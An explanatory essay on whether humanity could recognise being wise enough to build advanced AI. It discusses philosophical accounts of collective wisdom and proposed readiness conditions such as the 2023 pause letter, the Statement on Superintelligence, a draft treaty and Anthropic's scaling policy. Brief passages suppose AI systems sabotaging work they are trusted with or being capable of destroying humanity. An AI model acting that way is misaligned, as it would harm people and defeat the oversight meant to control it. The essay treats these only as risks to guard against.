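# Is Humanity Wise Enough to Build Advanced AI? Whether Readiness Could Be Recognised and Judged

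## What would it mean for humanity to be wise enough for advanced AI?

Many people who worry about artificial intelligence think humanity should not build the most powerful systems until it is wise enough to do so safely. This view combines an engineering question, whether a machine will do what its makers intend, with a much older one, whether a society can hold great power without ruining itself. The worry behind it goes back at least to the first nuclear weapons. Astronomers, philosophers, AI researchers and at least one head of an AI company have voiced it since, but few of them have said what would count as wise enough.

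Advanced AI, in this debate, is AI able to do most human intellectual work or to transform society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Superintelligence is the extreme case, AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. One campaigner against it uses almost the same definition in Asia Times. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) instead reserves the word for systems that go far beyond human performance, and describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the point at which a machine matches that performance at all tasks. Fortune (2025) gives a definition that requires the machine to outperform "the entirety of humanity" at most tasks. This is a much higher threshold, because a system could outperform any single person at nearly everything and still fall short of what eight billion people achieve together through laboratories, markets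 and argument. A ban on AI that outperforms any individual might therefore take effect years before a ban on AI that outperforms humanity as a whole.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, released the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025). It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable, and strong public buy-in. This is a readiness criterion, meaning a stated condition that must hold before anyone develops or deploys advanced AI. A threshold is more exacting, because it is the point on a scale of maturity or risk at which going ahead becomes acceptable. The statement asks for "broad" consensus and "strong" buy-in but sets no threshold for either, such as a share of researchers or a polling figure.

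The statement also does not mention wisdom. Collective wisdom is a group's disposition to judge well about ends and risks and to act on that judgement. It differs from the group's knowledge and its power. Scientific consensus is mostly a matter of knowledge, and strong public buy-in can come from an unwise public. Institutional maturity comes closer, since it is the ability of governments, companies and international bodies to foresee, agree on and enforce sound decisions. But mature institutions could also enforce a bad end efficiently, so maturity is at best a large part of wisdom.

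### Power ahead of wisdom

The modern form of the worry owes a lot to Carl Sagan, the American astronomer who helped to discover the possibility of nuclear winter. In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994) he traced the dangers of technology to the fact that "we have become powerful without becoming commensurately wise". In *Billions and Billions* (1997) he asked whether it would be wise to give a handgun to an infant, a toddler, a preadolescent or a teenager, and allowed that perhaps no civilian should have an automatic weapon. He also imagined decades passing between pulling the trigger and anyone noticing that somebody had been hit. The series of ages suggests that a species could become mature enough for a dangerous technology, but if the harm takes decades to appear, it might not get timely feedback about whether it has.

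Nicholas Maxwell, a philosopher at University College London, has made a related case for more than forty years, and he blames universities. *How Wisdom Can Help Solve Global Problems* distinguishes learning about the universe, which humanity in essence worked out how to do in the seventeenth century, from learning how to become civilised, which it has not worked out. By wisdom he means wanting, trying and being able to discover and achieve what is of value in life, for oneself and others, and this includes knowledge. He criticises what he calls knowledge-inquiry, still the dominant pattern of academic work, in which academics pursue knowledge first, hope to apply it later, and keep values and proposals for action outside the intellectual domain.

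His argument uses four rules of rational problem solving: state the basic problem and keep improving the statement; propose solutions and criticise them; break the problem into specialised ones; and keep the specialised work and the basic problem connected. He says universities are splendid at breaking problems up but neglect the other three rules. In wisdom-inquiry, the central academic task would be to articulate problems of living and criticise possible actions. Physics and the other specialisms would inform that work and be guided by it.

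A little evidence supports the diagnosis. *The wisdom of sages* (Cottey, 2011) draws on a survey of 57 university nuclear physics textbooks, which almost entirely avoid the subject of nuclear weapons. But this omission does not show that physicists ignore the consequences of their work. Many of the scientists who built the bomb went on to found the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and to ask in public whether they had created something that could end humanity. Academic philosophers have mostly not taken up Maxwell's argument, as Maxwell himself complains, so it has been tested less than such a large claim needs.

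Toby Ord's picture of humanity as an adolescent has caught on. In *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves Without the Wisdom to Ensure That We Don't*, Ord (2020) compares humanity's 200,000 years with the roughly one million that a typical species lasts. He concludes that we are about the age of an adolescent who is old enough to get into trouble but too young to have thought through how to act. If a species' lifespan is scaled to a human life, a four-year election cycle lasts only hours, and a politician who looks three elections ahead is planning for half a day. Ord calls this kind of imprudence and impatience civilisational vices. He thinks disaster is avoidable, and he regards technology as essential to any good future.

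By January 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had taken up the image in *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Kahn (2026) describes as a 20,000-word warning about imminent risks. Amodei recalls a scene from *Contact*, the film of Sagan's novel, in which an astronomer says she would ask an alien civilisation how it survived its technological adolescence. He finds it "deeply unclear" whether our social, political and technological systems have the maturity for what is coming, but he also calls the passage through this adolescence inevitable. One can evidently fully share Sagan's worry without concluding that humanity can wait.

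The analogy assumes that species mature roughly on schedule, as teenagers do, which nobody has shown. Humanity's age in the analogy also depends on the lifespan chosen. In the same talk, Ord mentions the horseshoe crab, which has lasted 450 million years. If humanity had that long ahead of it, we would be not quite two weeks old on the scale of an eighty-year life. Most importantly, teenagers live among adults who have been through adolescence and can say whether they are ready. Humanity has nobody like that to ask, which gives force to the scene in *Contact* where the astronomer wants to ask someone older.

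### Four claims in one

"Wait until we are wise enough" sounds like a single proposition. It contains at least four.

1. Humanity needs more wisdom than it has before it builds advanced AI.
2. Some attainable level of wisdom would be enough.
3. People could recognise that level when they reached it.
4. They would act on the recognition, by holding back until then and by letting it decide what they do afterwards.

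Each of these can be false while the others are true. The claim that wisdom is needed would be false if careful engineering alone could keep even a rather foolish society from harm. It would also be false if humanity could become wise only with the machines' help, a possibility left open by Anders Sandberg, whose work on civilisations is discussed below. Sagan doubted the claim of sufficiency in the case of automatic weapons. Perhaps some kinds of power are unsafe to hold at any degree of maturity, in which case the honest policy is a permanent ban and talk of readiness only confuses matters.

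Recognition could also fail because humanity would be judging itself, and a society that lacks wisdom may well lack the wisdom to notice. A timid society might make the opposite mistake and never believe that it was ready. Even if everyone agrees on what counts as ready, one government or company that goes ahead early can undo the benefit of everyone else's waiting.

How many of these claims a person needs depends on what they are arguing for. Someone who wants advanced AI never to exist can rely on the claim of need and deny that any level would suffice. Someone who wants a moratorium (an agreed or imposed halt, with or without a stated end) that lifts when humanity is ready needs all four claims. An opponent of waiting has to refute only one, but refuting one of the later claims does not show that going ahead now is safe.

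### A safe machine and a fit society

Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, argues that most of the problem would remain even if engineers built an extremely capable system that did exactly what its operator told it to do. Such a system could do enormous harm in the service of someone like Vladimir Putin or a group like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult that sought weapons to kill nearly everyone. On his view, how much power the system confers matters more than whether that power goes to a user or stays with the machine. He especially fears what he calls recipes for ruin, simple and inexpensive instructions that an ordinary person or small group could follow to do catastrophic damage. No such recipe is known today, but Nielsen thinks superintelligence would probably speed up the discovery of some.

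He admits that this rests on intuition, and that people from different disciplines have different intuitions about how much destructive potential lies hidden in the physical world. But if we accept it, a system's safety also depends on the society around it. A pathogen that would devastate one population does little harm to one that is immune, and missiles are less dangerous if an effective shield was invented first. So a society's fitness to hold advanced AI consists partly of vaccines, other defences and luck in the order of inventions. The defences are physical things rather than a form of wisdom, though wisdom might lead people to build them in time.

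A society could also be thoroughly wise and still not know how to control a superintelligence, because good judgement does not supply the technical knowledge needed to make one safe. Such a society would recognise this and decline to build one. It would be ready to decide whether to build a superintelligence without being ready to build it, and the phrase "wise enough" is easily used for both kinds of readiness.

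Then there is the matter of what wisdom should be measured against. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, writes of a growing gap between our power and our wisdom, which makes the standard a relative one. Let W stand for how wise a society is, P for the power it holds, and R(P) for the wisdom that this much power demands. An absolute standard fixes some level and asks whether W has reached it. The relative standard asks whether

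W ≥ R(P),

and since R rises with P, a society might grow wiser every decade and be less ready at the end of each one. Advanced AI adds to P itself. The comparison that counts is therefore between W and R(P + ΔP), where ΔP is the power that the new machines would bring and that nobody has yet had any practice in handling. One consequence is that slowing the growth of power helps just as much as becoming wiser. Another is that a halt on AI alone may not keep the target still, because biology and weapons engineering carry on. The letters are only bookkeeping, though. Talk of a "gap" assumes a scale that holds both quantities, and nobody has one.

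Ord thinks the gap between humanity's power and its wisdom is growing, since wisdom has grown only falteringly, if at all. Nielsen offers what is probably the best evidence on the other side. Over the past four centuries, science has put far more power into individual hands, yet interpersonal violence has fallen and most people have become much safer. So far, norms and institutions have increased safety faster than inventors have created danger. Ord, however, estimates that the chance of existential catastrophe was about 1% in the last century and is about one in six in this one, though he concedes that nobody can give such figures with precision. Both could be right, because a society can get steadily better at preventing murder while its arsenals grow, and long success at preventing murder is weak evidence about the danger from those arsenals.

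### Can a whole civilisation be wise?

Calling humanity wise treats billions of people as a single person, which may be only a figure of speech. Sandberg (2025), in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*, asks whether humanity could literally be wise.

The simplest answer is the summative one, that a group has a virtue if most of its members have it. Plato's version was narrower, since he thought a state was wise because its ruling class was. A thought experiment by Maxwell, who doesn't use the term "summative", suggests that most people could be wise without the world being wise. He supposes that 60% of humanity became wise overnight. He thinks they would see at once that the world's great problems need solving, and that most would want governments to adopt ten policies, including progressive nuclear disarmament, a steadily rising tax on carbon emissions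 and a democratic world government. He expects democracies to adopt these policies eventually. But he cites a 2016 index that listed only 19 full democracies and 51 authoritarian regimes, and he expects a long, hard struggle to get wisdom into politics, industry, law and the military.

Maxwell also assumes that the wise 60% would largely agree with one another and with him, which isn't obvious. Thoughtful people disagree about world government, and if they disagree about what a wise humanity would do, they will also disagree about whether humanity is wise.

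Non-summative accounts place a group's virtue in features that only the group has, such as its procedures and institutions. Individual scientists can be vain and biased while the scientific community, through its routines for catching mistakes, slowly arrives at better theories. Similarly, a crew can navigate a large naval vessel that no single sailor could. Sandberg compares several definitions of this kind that philosophers have offered. On Miranda Fricker's, as the philosophers Ryan and Meghan Byerly formulate it, a group has a virtue if and only if its members, acting as members, commit themselves to the virtue's end because that end is good, and reliably achieve it. Because the members need this commitment only in their role, a juror who cares little about justice at home can still join in a jury's commitment to it. The Byerlys' own definition says that a group has a virtue to the extent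 that it is disposed to behave in ways characteristic of that virtue in the appropriate circumstances.

Fricker's definition sets a condition that a group either meets or does not, although "reliably" is a matter of degree. The Byerlys' definition treats wisdom itself as a matter of degree and sets no threshold. A civilisation could therefore be somewhat wise, and a further argument would have to settle how much wisdom is enough.

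Sandberg's test case is the market, where self-interested traders may bring about general prosperity without anybody aiming at it. According to the philosopher Donald Beggs, a group that stably shows virtuous behaviour can have a virtue even if none of its members deserves the credit, and on that account the market qualifies. Sandberg says that Fricker and the Byerlys would both deny that the market has a virtue. Fricker clearly would, since no trader commits to the common good. The Byerlys' definition mentions only dispositions to behave in ways characteristic of a virtue, so it excludes the market only if behaving in those ways includes acting from the right motive.

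Sandberg needs several further steps to extend his argument from committees to civilisations. He defines a civilisation as a social structure that holds together over long periods and distances and whose parts coordinate closely, and he grants that people may dispute whether humanity as a whole is coordinated enough yet. He argues that civilisations have something like character, because they have pursued similar goals in recognisably different ways: Vikings settled opportunistically where they had wintered, Greek cities planned their colonies, and the Chinese empire expanded mainly by integrating and governing its neighbours. He then considers the objection that history follows laws no one chooses, which would make praise and blame irrelevant. Borrowing from Karl Popper, he replies that ideas change history and nobody can predict an idea before having it. His example is the Bretton Woods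 monetary system of 1944, which came out of one meeting of particular people and owed a fair amount to chance.

That reply shows that history could have gone otherwise, but not yet that humanity acts for reasons. Sandberg himself remarks that an earthquake also starts with the slip of a single grain, and nobody calls an earthquake an agent. The argument therefore depends on his further point that institutions take in information, deliberate and produce coordinated action over long periods. He calls humanity's present capacity for autonomy "questionable" because the world's states answer to no common authority, though treaties and courts sometimes achieve global change. A single world authority would not necessarily fix this, since it might reduce risk effectively and still be profoundly unvirtuous. He concludes that a civilisation can in principle have virtues and that ours may slowly be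 acquiring the sort of agency that virtue requires, which is a weaker claim than that humanity is wise or unwise.

A critic might object that the vocabulary of virtue is wrong for this question. The philosopher Luciano Floridi has worried that virtue ethics, if misapplied, fosters a narrow individualism when the world needs cooperation. *Designing a Future Worth Wanting* (2022), a paper on virtue ethics in the design of computer systems, draws on Shannon Vallor to reply that the tradition has always treated persons as embedded in relationships and communities, and that nobody cultivates virtue alone. This reply establishes that individuals need communities in order to become good, but it leaves open whether a community can itself be good, which is the question Fricker and the others discussed earlier address.

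The most useful part of Sandberg's paper is the requirement, carried over from individual ethics, that good conduct counts as virtue only if it comes about for the right internal reasons, not by accident or habit. In his clearest example, a totalitarian world or one of mutually assured destruction could be peaceful, but a properly peaceful civilisation avoids war because its people defuse their conflicts without violence.

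The cause of a past success matters even to someone who cares only about outcomes, such as whether nuclear weapons go unused, because it affects what the success can help us predict. Advanced AI would put humanity in circumstances it has never met, and a past success is evidence about how humanity would fare in them only if its cause will still be operating. A habit of noticing danger and responding to it might carry over, but nobody can count on luck to do so. Market self-interest falls somewhere in between, since it dependably produces good behaviour for as long as that behaviour pays.

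This also explains why Sandberg resists leaving wisdom for later. Some writers imagine humanity first reaching existential security, a lasting state of low risk of existential catastrophe, and then undertaking a long reflection, in which it works out what future it wants before doing anything irreversible. Sandberg objects that a civilisation needs virtue to reach that security.

### Clever groups and wise reasoners

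Psychological research on how well groups think might offer a shortcut. *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yang and Sandberg, 2022) proposes treating the management of catastrophic risk as a problem of collective intelligence, meaning a group's ability to process distributed information effectively. The outcome of many disasters does depend on whether governments and scientific communities can pool what their members know.

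The best-known attempt to measure such an ability is *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), by Anita Woolley and colleagues. They put 699 people into groups of two to five and gave the groups tasks including puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation over limited resources. Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at others, and a single statistical factor accounted for about 43% of the variation in the first of their two studies. The same kind of pattern leads psychologists to speak of general intelligence in individuals. Surprisingly, a group's score was only weakly related to the average intelligence of its members or to that of its cleverest member. Groups did better when members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes and when they took turns speaking more equally.

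Later work has disputed nearly every part of this. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson (2017) re-analysed data from this line of research and found little support for a general factor. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta (2017) tested their own groups and attributed most of the differences to the members' individual IQ. Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues (2021) pooled 22 samples, covering 1,356 groups, and reported that the factor held up and that how members worked together mattered more than their individual skill. The dataset is large, but some of it comes from the researchers who proposed the idea, and how to interpret it is still disputed.

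Even if the factor is real, it concerns small groups working for a few hours on tasks that an experimenter chose and knew how to score. Wisdom includes the choice of task. A team of weapon designers could share information well, take equal turns and excel at every stage of building a weapon that nobody should build. Collective intelligence is probably part of what a wise civilisation needs, since it is hard to judge risks well while losing track of what is known about them. But a high score would not show whether a civilisation was using its intelligence for anything sensible.

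Psychologists who study wisdom directly come closer to answering this question. *The Science of Wisdom in a Polarized World* (Grossmann et al., 2020) tries to state what researchers in the field agree on. Its common model has a moral side, which includes balancing one's own interests against other people's and an orientation towards shared humanity. The model also includes "perspectival metacognition", which means recognising the limits of one's knowledge, considering several points of view, and adapting to context. This fits Maxwell's insistence that wisdom concerns value as well as knowledge. But the model describes how one person thinks, and applying it to a civilisation requires the philosophical bridge that Sandberg is trying to build.

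Grossmann and Ethan Kross reported in 2014 that people reason more wisely about a friend's troubles than about their own, which is a reason to be cautious about humanity judging its own wisdom. In their experiments the bias shrank when people thought about their own problem as if it were somebody else's. Perhaps institutions could do something similar for humanity by giving the judgement to people with less at stake, though with advanced AI it is hard to think who those people would be.

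### The ozone layer as a test case

The usual example of humanity handling a dangerous technology wisely is its response to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the ozone-depleting gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Sandberg lists this response among past cases of technological stewardship. The outcome was good, but that leaves open whether humanity acted wisely.

The response to ozone depletion supports the case for humanity's wisdom. It followed the route Sandberg describes for environmental concern in general, from observation through public argument to law. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Nobody had yet seen such damage, but the United States still banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985,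 and in September 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production by half, while researchers were still arguing about what had caused the hole. In 1990 they agreed to end production altogether and set up a fund to help poorer countries comply. Humanity here looks much like a group that judges a risk, acts before the proof is complete and corrects itself as evidence comes in.

The case for luck is about as strong. A small number of companies made most of the CFCs, so governments had few parties to persuade, and substitutes turned out to be affordable. The harm included skin cancer among voters in rich countries, and the American government's own analysis found that the benefits of control far exceeded the costs, so much the same policy would have made sense out of self-interest alone. The use of chlorine rather than bromine was also lucky, since nobody had chosen it to protect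 the ozone layer. Bromine destroys far more ozone, atom for atom, and Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out in his Nobel lecture that industry might have developed bromine compounds instead. In that case, he said, the world would have faced a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in all seasons during the 1970s, before anyone was prepared for it.

The two stories are connected, because the prospect of regulation helped produce the cheap substitutes that made regulation easy. DuPont, the largest producer, had let its research on alternatives lapse around 1980, when further regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed it when international controls seemed possible again. Luck with the chemistry gave people time, and they deserve credit for using it.

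To tell wisdom from luck, we would need to know whether the same governments would have acted if restraint had been expensive. Climate change comes close to testing this. Many of the same states, advised by scientists through similar channels, signed a framework convention in 1992 on much the same model as the ozone treaties. Fossil fuels were far harder to replace than spray-can propellants, and global emissions kept rising for decades. On Fricker's definition, this counts against the idea that governments had committed themselves to protecting the atmosphere because it was good, since the commitment did not reliably hold when protection cost more. The Byerlys' definition allows the more favourable judgement that humanity has some disposition to act prudently about the atmosphere, which it shows when doing so is cheap.

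That is real evidence, but it covers only some of the cases that matter for AI, because nobody in 1987 had to give up refrigeration. The *Statement on Superintelligence* accepts that AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity. To the extent that those benefits depend on the more powerful systems, waiting means going without them for years, with no obvious substitute.

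## What conditions for going ahead have been proposed?

People who ask the world to wait for the benefits of advanced AI usually say something about when the wait could end. Some of their proposals are a single sentence long, and the longest is a draft treaty with numbered articles. The proposals also differ on who should decide when to go ahead, and several don't specify anyone.

### The pause letter of 2023

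The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It was published in March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and eventually drew more than 31,000 signatures. The letter said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all the key actors. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, it said, governments should impose a moratorium.

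"Pause Giant AI Experiments" proposes that laboratories develop powerful AI systems only once there is confidence that the effects will be good and the risks "manageable". This confidence must be well justified and must increase with the size of a system's potential effects, so a system that could upend the labour market would need a stronger case than one that drafts emails. That is sensible, but the letter gives no scale for confidence or for effects. It also doesn't say whose confidence counts, except that unelected technology leaders must not make such decisions.

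The six-month period fits badly with the confidence condition, which has no date. Nine days later the institute answered its critics in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Some had complained that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. The institute replied that the total computation used in training is a good proxy for a system's power, so a pause could apply to training runs above some amount. It also conceded that the work would undoubtedly take longer than six months, and hoped that a pause would channel the political will to do it. The institute therefore proposed six months as a start rather than as a forecast of when anyone would be confident.

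During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Any system that followed the protocols would have to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", which is roughly the standard of proof in a criminal trial. But the drafters cited as legal precedent the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and those principles only forbid an "unreasonable safety risk". That is a much weaker standard. Most people consider the risk of driving reasonable, for example, even though they wouldn't call cars safe beyond a reasonable doubt.

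The drafters also wanted developers and policymakers to build institutions faster, including dedicated regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm, and well-resourced bodies to cope with economic and political disruption. This comes close to describing institutional maturity, but the drafters did not make the end of the pause depend on any of it.

No laboratory paused. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recalls that he declined to sign the letter but was glad it existed. He now thinks he was wrong to be glad, because opponents have used the letter for years to mock anyone who warns about future systems.

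### Scientific consensus and public buy-in

The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 has a much narrower target. Mowshowitz, who signed this one, stresses that it leaves ordinary AI alone. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before there is" a broad consensus among scientists that the work "will be done safely and controllably", as well as strong buy-in from the public, according to the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). The institute has since counted more than 134,000 signatures.

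The phrase "not lifted before" makes the two conditions necessary but not sufficient. A government could agree that both have been met and still keep the prohibition without contradicting anything it had signed.

Taken literally, the words "will be done" in the first condition require scientists to forecast how companies and governments will behave, which implicitly makes institutional maturity part of the condition. Computer scientists have no special authority on that. Suppose researchers found a method that reliably kept a superintelligence under control, but the method was slow and expensive, and the leading companies were in a hurry. Scientists could then agree that superintelligence *can* be built safely and still doubt that it *will* be.

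The definition of the forbidden systems also varies slightly. The statement's introduction describes systems that significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but Hardin writes "most cognitive tasks". A system that outperformed everyone at research, programming and persuasion but was poor at a fair number of other tasks could meet Hardin's definition without meeting the one in the introduction.

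The signatories quoted in the press release do not all seem to want the same thing. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, says the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. On his reading, it works much like a licensing rule that requires the builder to show the product is safe. Yoshua Bengio, the most cited AI scientist, wants researchers to work out how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", whether through the system's own misbehaviour or through someone's malice. That is a far stricter standard than adequate safety measures. The actor Stephen Fry calls superintelligence "a frontier too far" and says that by definition we could neither understand nor control it. If he is right about the definition, the first condition can never be met, and he has in effect signed a permanent ban. All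 three agree about what to do today, and their disagreement would become apparent only if the science improved.

Nobody has specified which public has to buy in to meet the second condition, or what it has to buy into. Alongside the statement, the institute published an American poll in which 64% wanted superintelligence held back until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The poll measures support for having the condition, not the buy-in that would satisfy it.

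### Are the conditions too vague to apply?

Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, found the statement counterproductive and silly. In the exchange that Mowshowitz recounts, Ball argued that any concrete version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". He argued that without global coordination, somebody will build superintelligence soon after it becomes technically possible, but that enough coordination to prevent this would create an organisation with essentially unchecked power. On this view, people are signing an agreeable sentence without noticing what carrying it out would require.

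Ball objected more specifically to the condition for lifting the ban. He wrote that he would have kept quiet if the statement had simply said that we should never do this. He worried about waiting until someone proves the technology safe, because he could not see how existing research would proceed under such a rule. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, was surprised, since he had imagined that the drafters included the condition as a concession to people like Ball. But Ball has a point. A permanent ban can work as a moral declaration, as the demand to abolish slavery did, but a ban that can be lifted requires someone to decide what evidence to accept and which experiments people may do to get it.

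The signatories mainly reply that a public statement sets a direction and the details can come later. Scott Alexander, another blogger, defended vague statements because they create common knowledge. People learn that many others share their concern, and can then work out specific plans together. He also asked why the implementation Ball feared would be worse than doing nothing. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, compared the statement to the campaign against child labour, whose supporters rightly demanded a ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement.

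Tegmark's comparison works well for the start of a prohibition. Campaigners against child labour could point to a small child in a cotton mill and leave the borderline cases to legislators. Similarly, nobody needs a precise definition of broad consensus to see that scientists do not now agree on how to control a superintelligence, so the condition is clearly unmet today. But the campaigners never needed a rule for lifting their ban. The statement's vagueness would become a problem if, say, 70% of researchers were satisfied and 55% of the public approved, because its signatories could then honestly disagree about whether the wait was over.

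A reader of Mowshowitz's post raised a different objection, asking whether any technology, from fire and the printing press to cellphones, ever met the two conditions. The reader suspected that they were an excuse for stopping AI more or less forever. People did adopt most technologies without waiting for consensus, but most technologies could not have killed everyone, and governments sometimes demand evidence first when the danger is plainer, as with new medicines. Mowshowitz doubts that anybody can ever prove a superintelligence safe. He would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level, because not building it also has large downsides. He wants that level to be very low, but gives no number.

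### The draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most obvious place to look for a later specification. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. They quote the 2025 statement and set out to describe what such a prohibition could look like in practice.

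Under one proposal, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. The coalition would also restrict research, because better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. The proposal presents these numbers as best guesses, but they are exact enough for an inspector to apply.

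They are much less exact about what would let it start again. A relaxation condition is a condition in an agreement that, once met, loosens its restrictions. Scher and colleagues write that the conditions "may include" four things, and that the details remain open to debate:

1. a strong field of alignment research (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) with a record, over years, of solving alignment-related problems;
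2. an established consensus that the methods for aligning a superintelligence work;
3. strong controls on misuse and proliferation;
4. a globally monitored AI development project that proceeds with due caution.

World leaders might add requirements on unemployment, concentration of power and geopolitical instability. Neither list includes public buy-in, which is one of the statement's two conditions.

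This imprecision is understandable, because nobody knows how hard alignment will be. The authors want governments to prepare for a halt that could last decades, which leaders could shorten if they later judged it safe. They say a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable but don't propose an acceptable figure.

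Scher and colleagues expect far tougher alignment problems to appear only at advanced levels of ability, where humanity could not recover from a failure. Their treaty exists to stop anyone from reaching those levels, so researchers would have to use weaker systems to build the record that the first condition requires. Somebody would then have to judge whether success on those systems carries over to more advanced ones. The decision to go ahead would therefore depend mostly on the second condition, the consensus that the methods work, and researchers would have to reach that consensus without a full test.

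The fourth condition is unusual because it describes what follows the halt as much as what would end it. Presumably the monitored project would be the one to build superintelligence, so lifting the restrictions would mean handing the work to a single supervised effort, not returning to open competition. The builders could not aim for Bengio's system that is incapable of harm, because the draft defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which leaves open only whether it would do so.

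The treaty would create an Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members. The council's proactive decisions would require consensus, and each member could veto recommendations from the technical body that proposes changes. If lifting restrictions also required consensus, either government could keep them in place by withholding agreement. But the paper acknowledges that the halt may not end this way. Leaders may come to fear that someone is building superintelligence in secret, and have to weigh that risk against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building it themselves. If the halt ended for that reason, its end would not show whether humanity had become ready.

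### Ready, or on track to be ready

The statement and the treaty are both about superintelligence. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on AGI readiness, worked on readiness for systems well short of that. When he resigned in October 2024, he wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that no frontier laboratory was ready, and neither was the world. He did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial.

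Brundage defined being ready for AGI as "readiness to safely, securely, and beneficially develop, deploy, and govern increasingly capable AI systems". This covers both companies, which develop and deploy the systems, and governments, which do most of the governing, including of the companies. So a very careful laboratory could be ready even if the rest of the world was not. Because the definition refers to "increasingly capable" systems, a society that was ready for this year's systems might not be ready for next year's. Brundage thinks that talk of AGI encourages a more binary way of thinking than makes sense.

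He also distinguished being ready now from being on track to be ready in time. A student halfway through medical school is not ready to operate but may be on track to be. He wrote that whether companies and the world are on track depends on their safety culture, on regulation, and on how hard safety turns out to be. He did not call for a pause in that post, and even encouraged most people to consider working at OpenAI. Anyone who cites him in favour of waiting therefore needs the further premise that the gap will not close in time. He gives that premise some support, since he considered the gaps large enough that he would work on AI policy for the rest of his career.

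Brundage offers no test of readiness and doesn't say who should judge it. He had told OpenAI's executives and board a fair amount about where the company fell short, but he doesn't list the shortcomings in the post, so his statement is useful mainly as testimony from someone well placed to know.

### Criteria that depend on the model

Companies have mostly adopted a different kind of criterion, based on if-then commitments. If a model shows a certain dangerous capability, the company must have certain safeguards in place. Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar ones.

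The trigger is a fact about the model, so a company can test whether a chatbot can help a science graduate make a chemical weapon without judging the maturity of humanity. This makes the criterion far easier to apply than the others. It also means that a society's wisdom doesn't affect the result, so a model with no dangerous capabilities passes even in a very foolish society.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets four points at which it recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely, or that their systems will not cause it. The first two concern AI help with chemical and biological weapons, one for people with basic training and the other for expert-backed teams. The third concerns AI systems that people rely on so heavily that the systems could carry out sabotage and make a later catastrophe more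 likely. The fourth is reached once a model could automate research enough to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. For Anthropic's own models, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. The board and a separate trust must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers are creating anyway.

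Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, also changed what Anthropic promises to do when its safeguards fall short. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the 2023 policy as requiring the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its scaling outran its safety procedures. Anthropic described a later version as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophe without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund point out that the promise always had an escape clause, which at first covered only an extreme emergency. From the second version on, it applied whenever another developer passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.

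The new policy replaces the general promise with narrower ones. Anthropic commits to delaying development and deployment in two situations, both involving models powerful enough to meet the automated-research test:

- It has a significant lead, with clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has the lead.
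- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that kind of argument. It will then delay until it at least matches their overall precautions.

Anthropic promises no delay outside these cases, although it clarified in April, in version 3.1, that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit (Anthropic, 2026).

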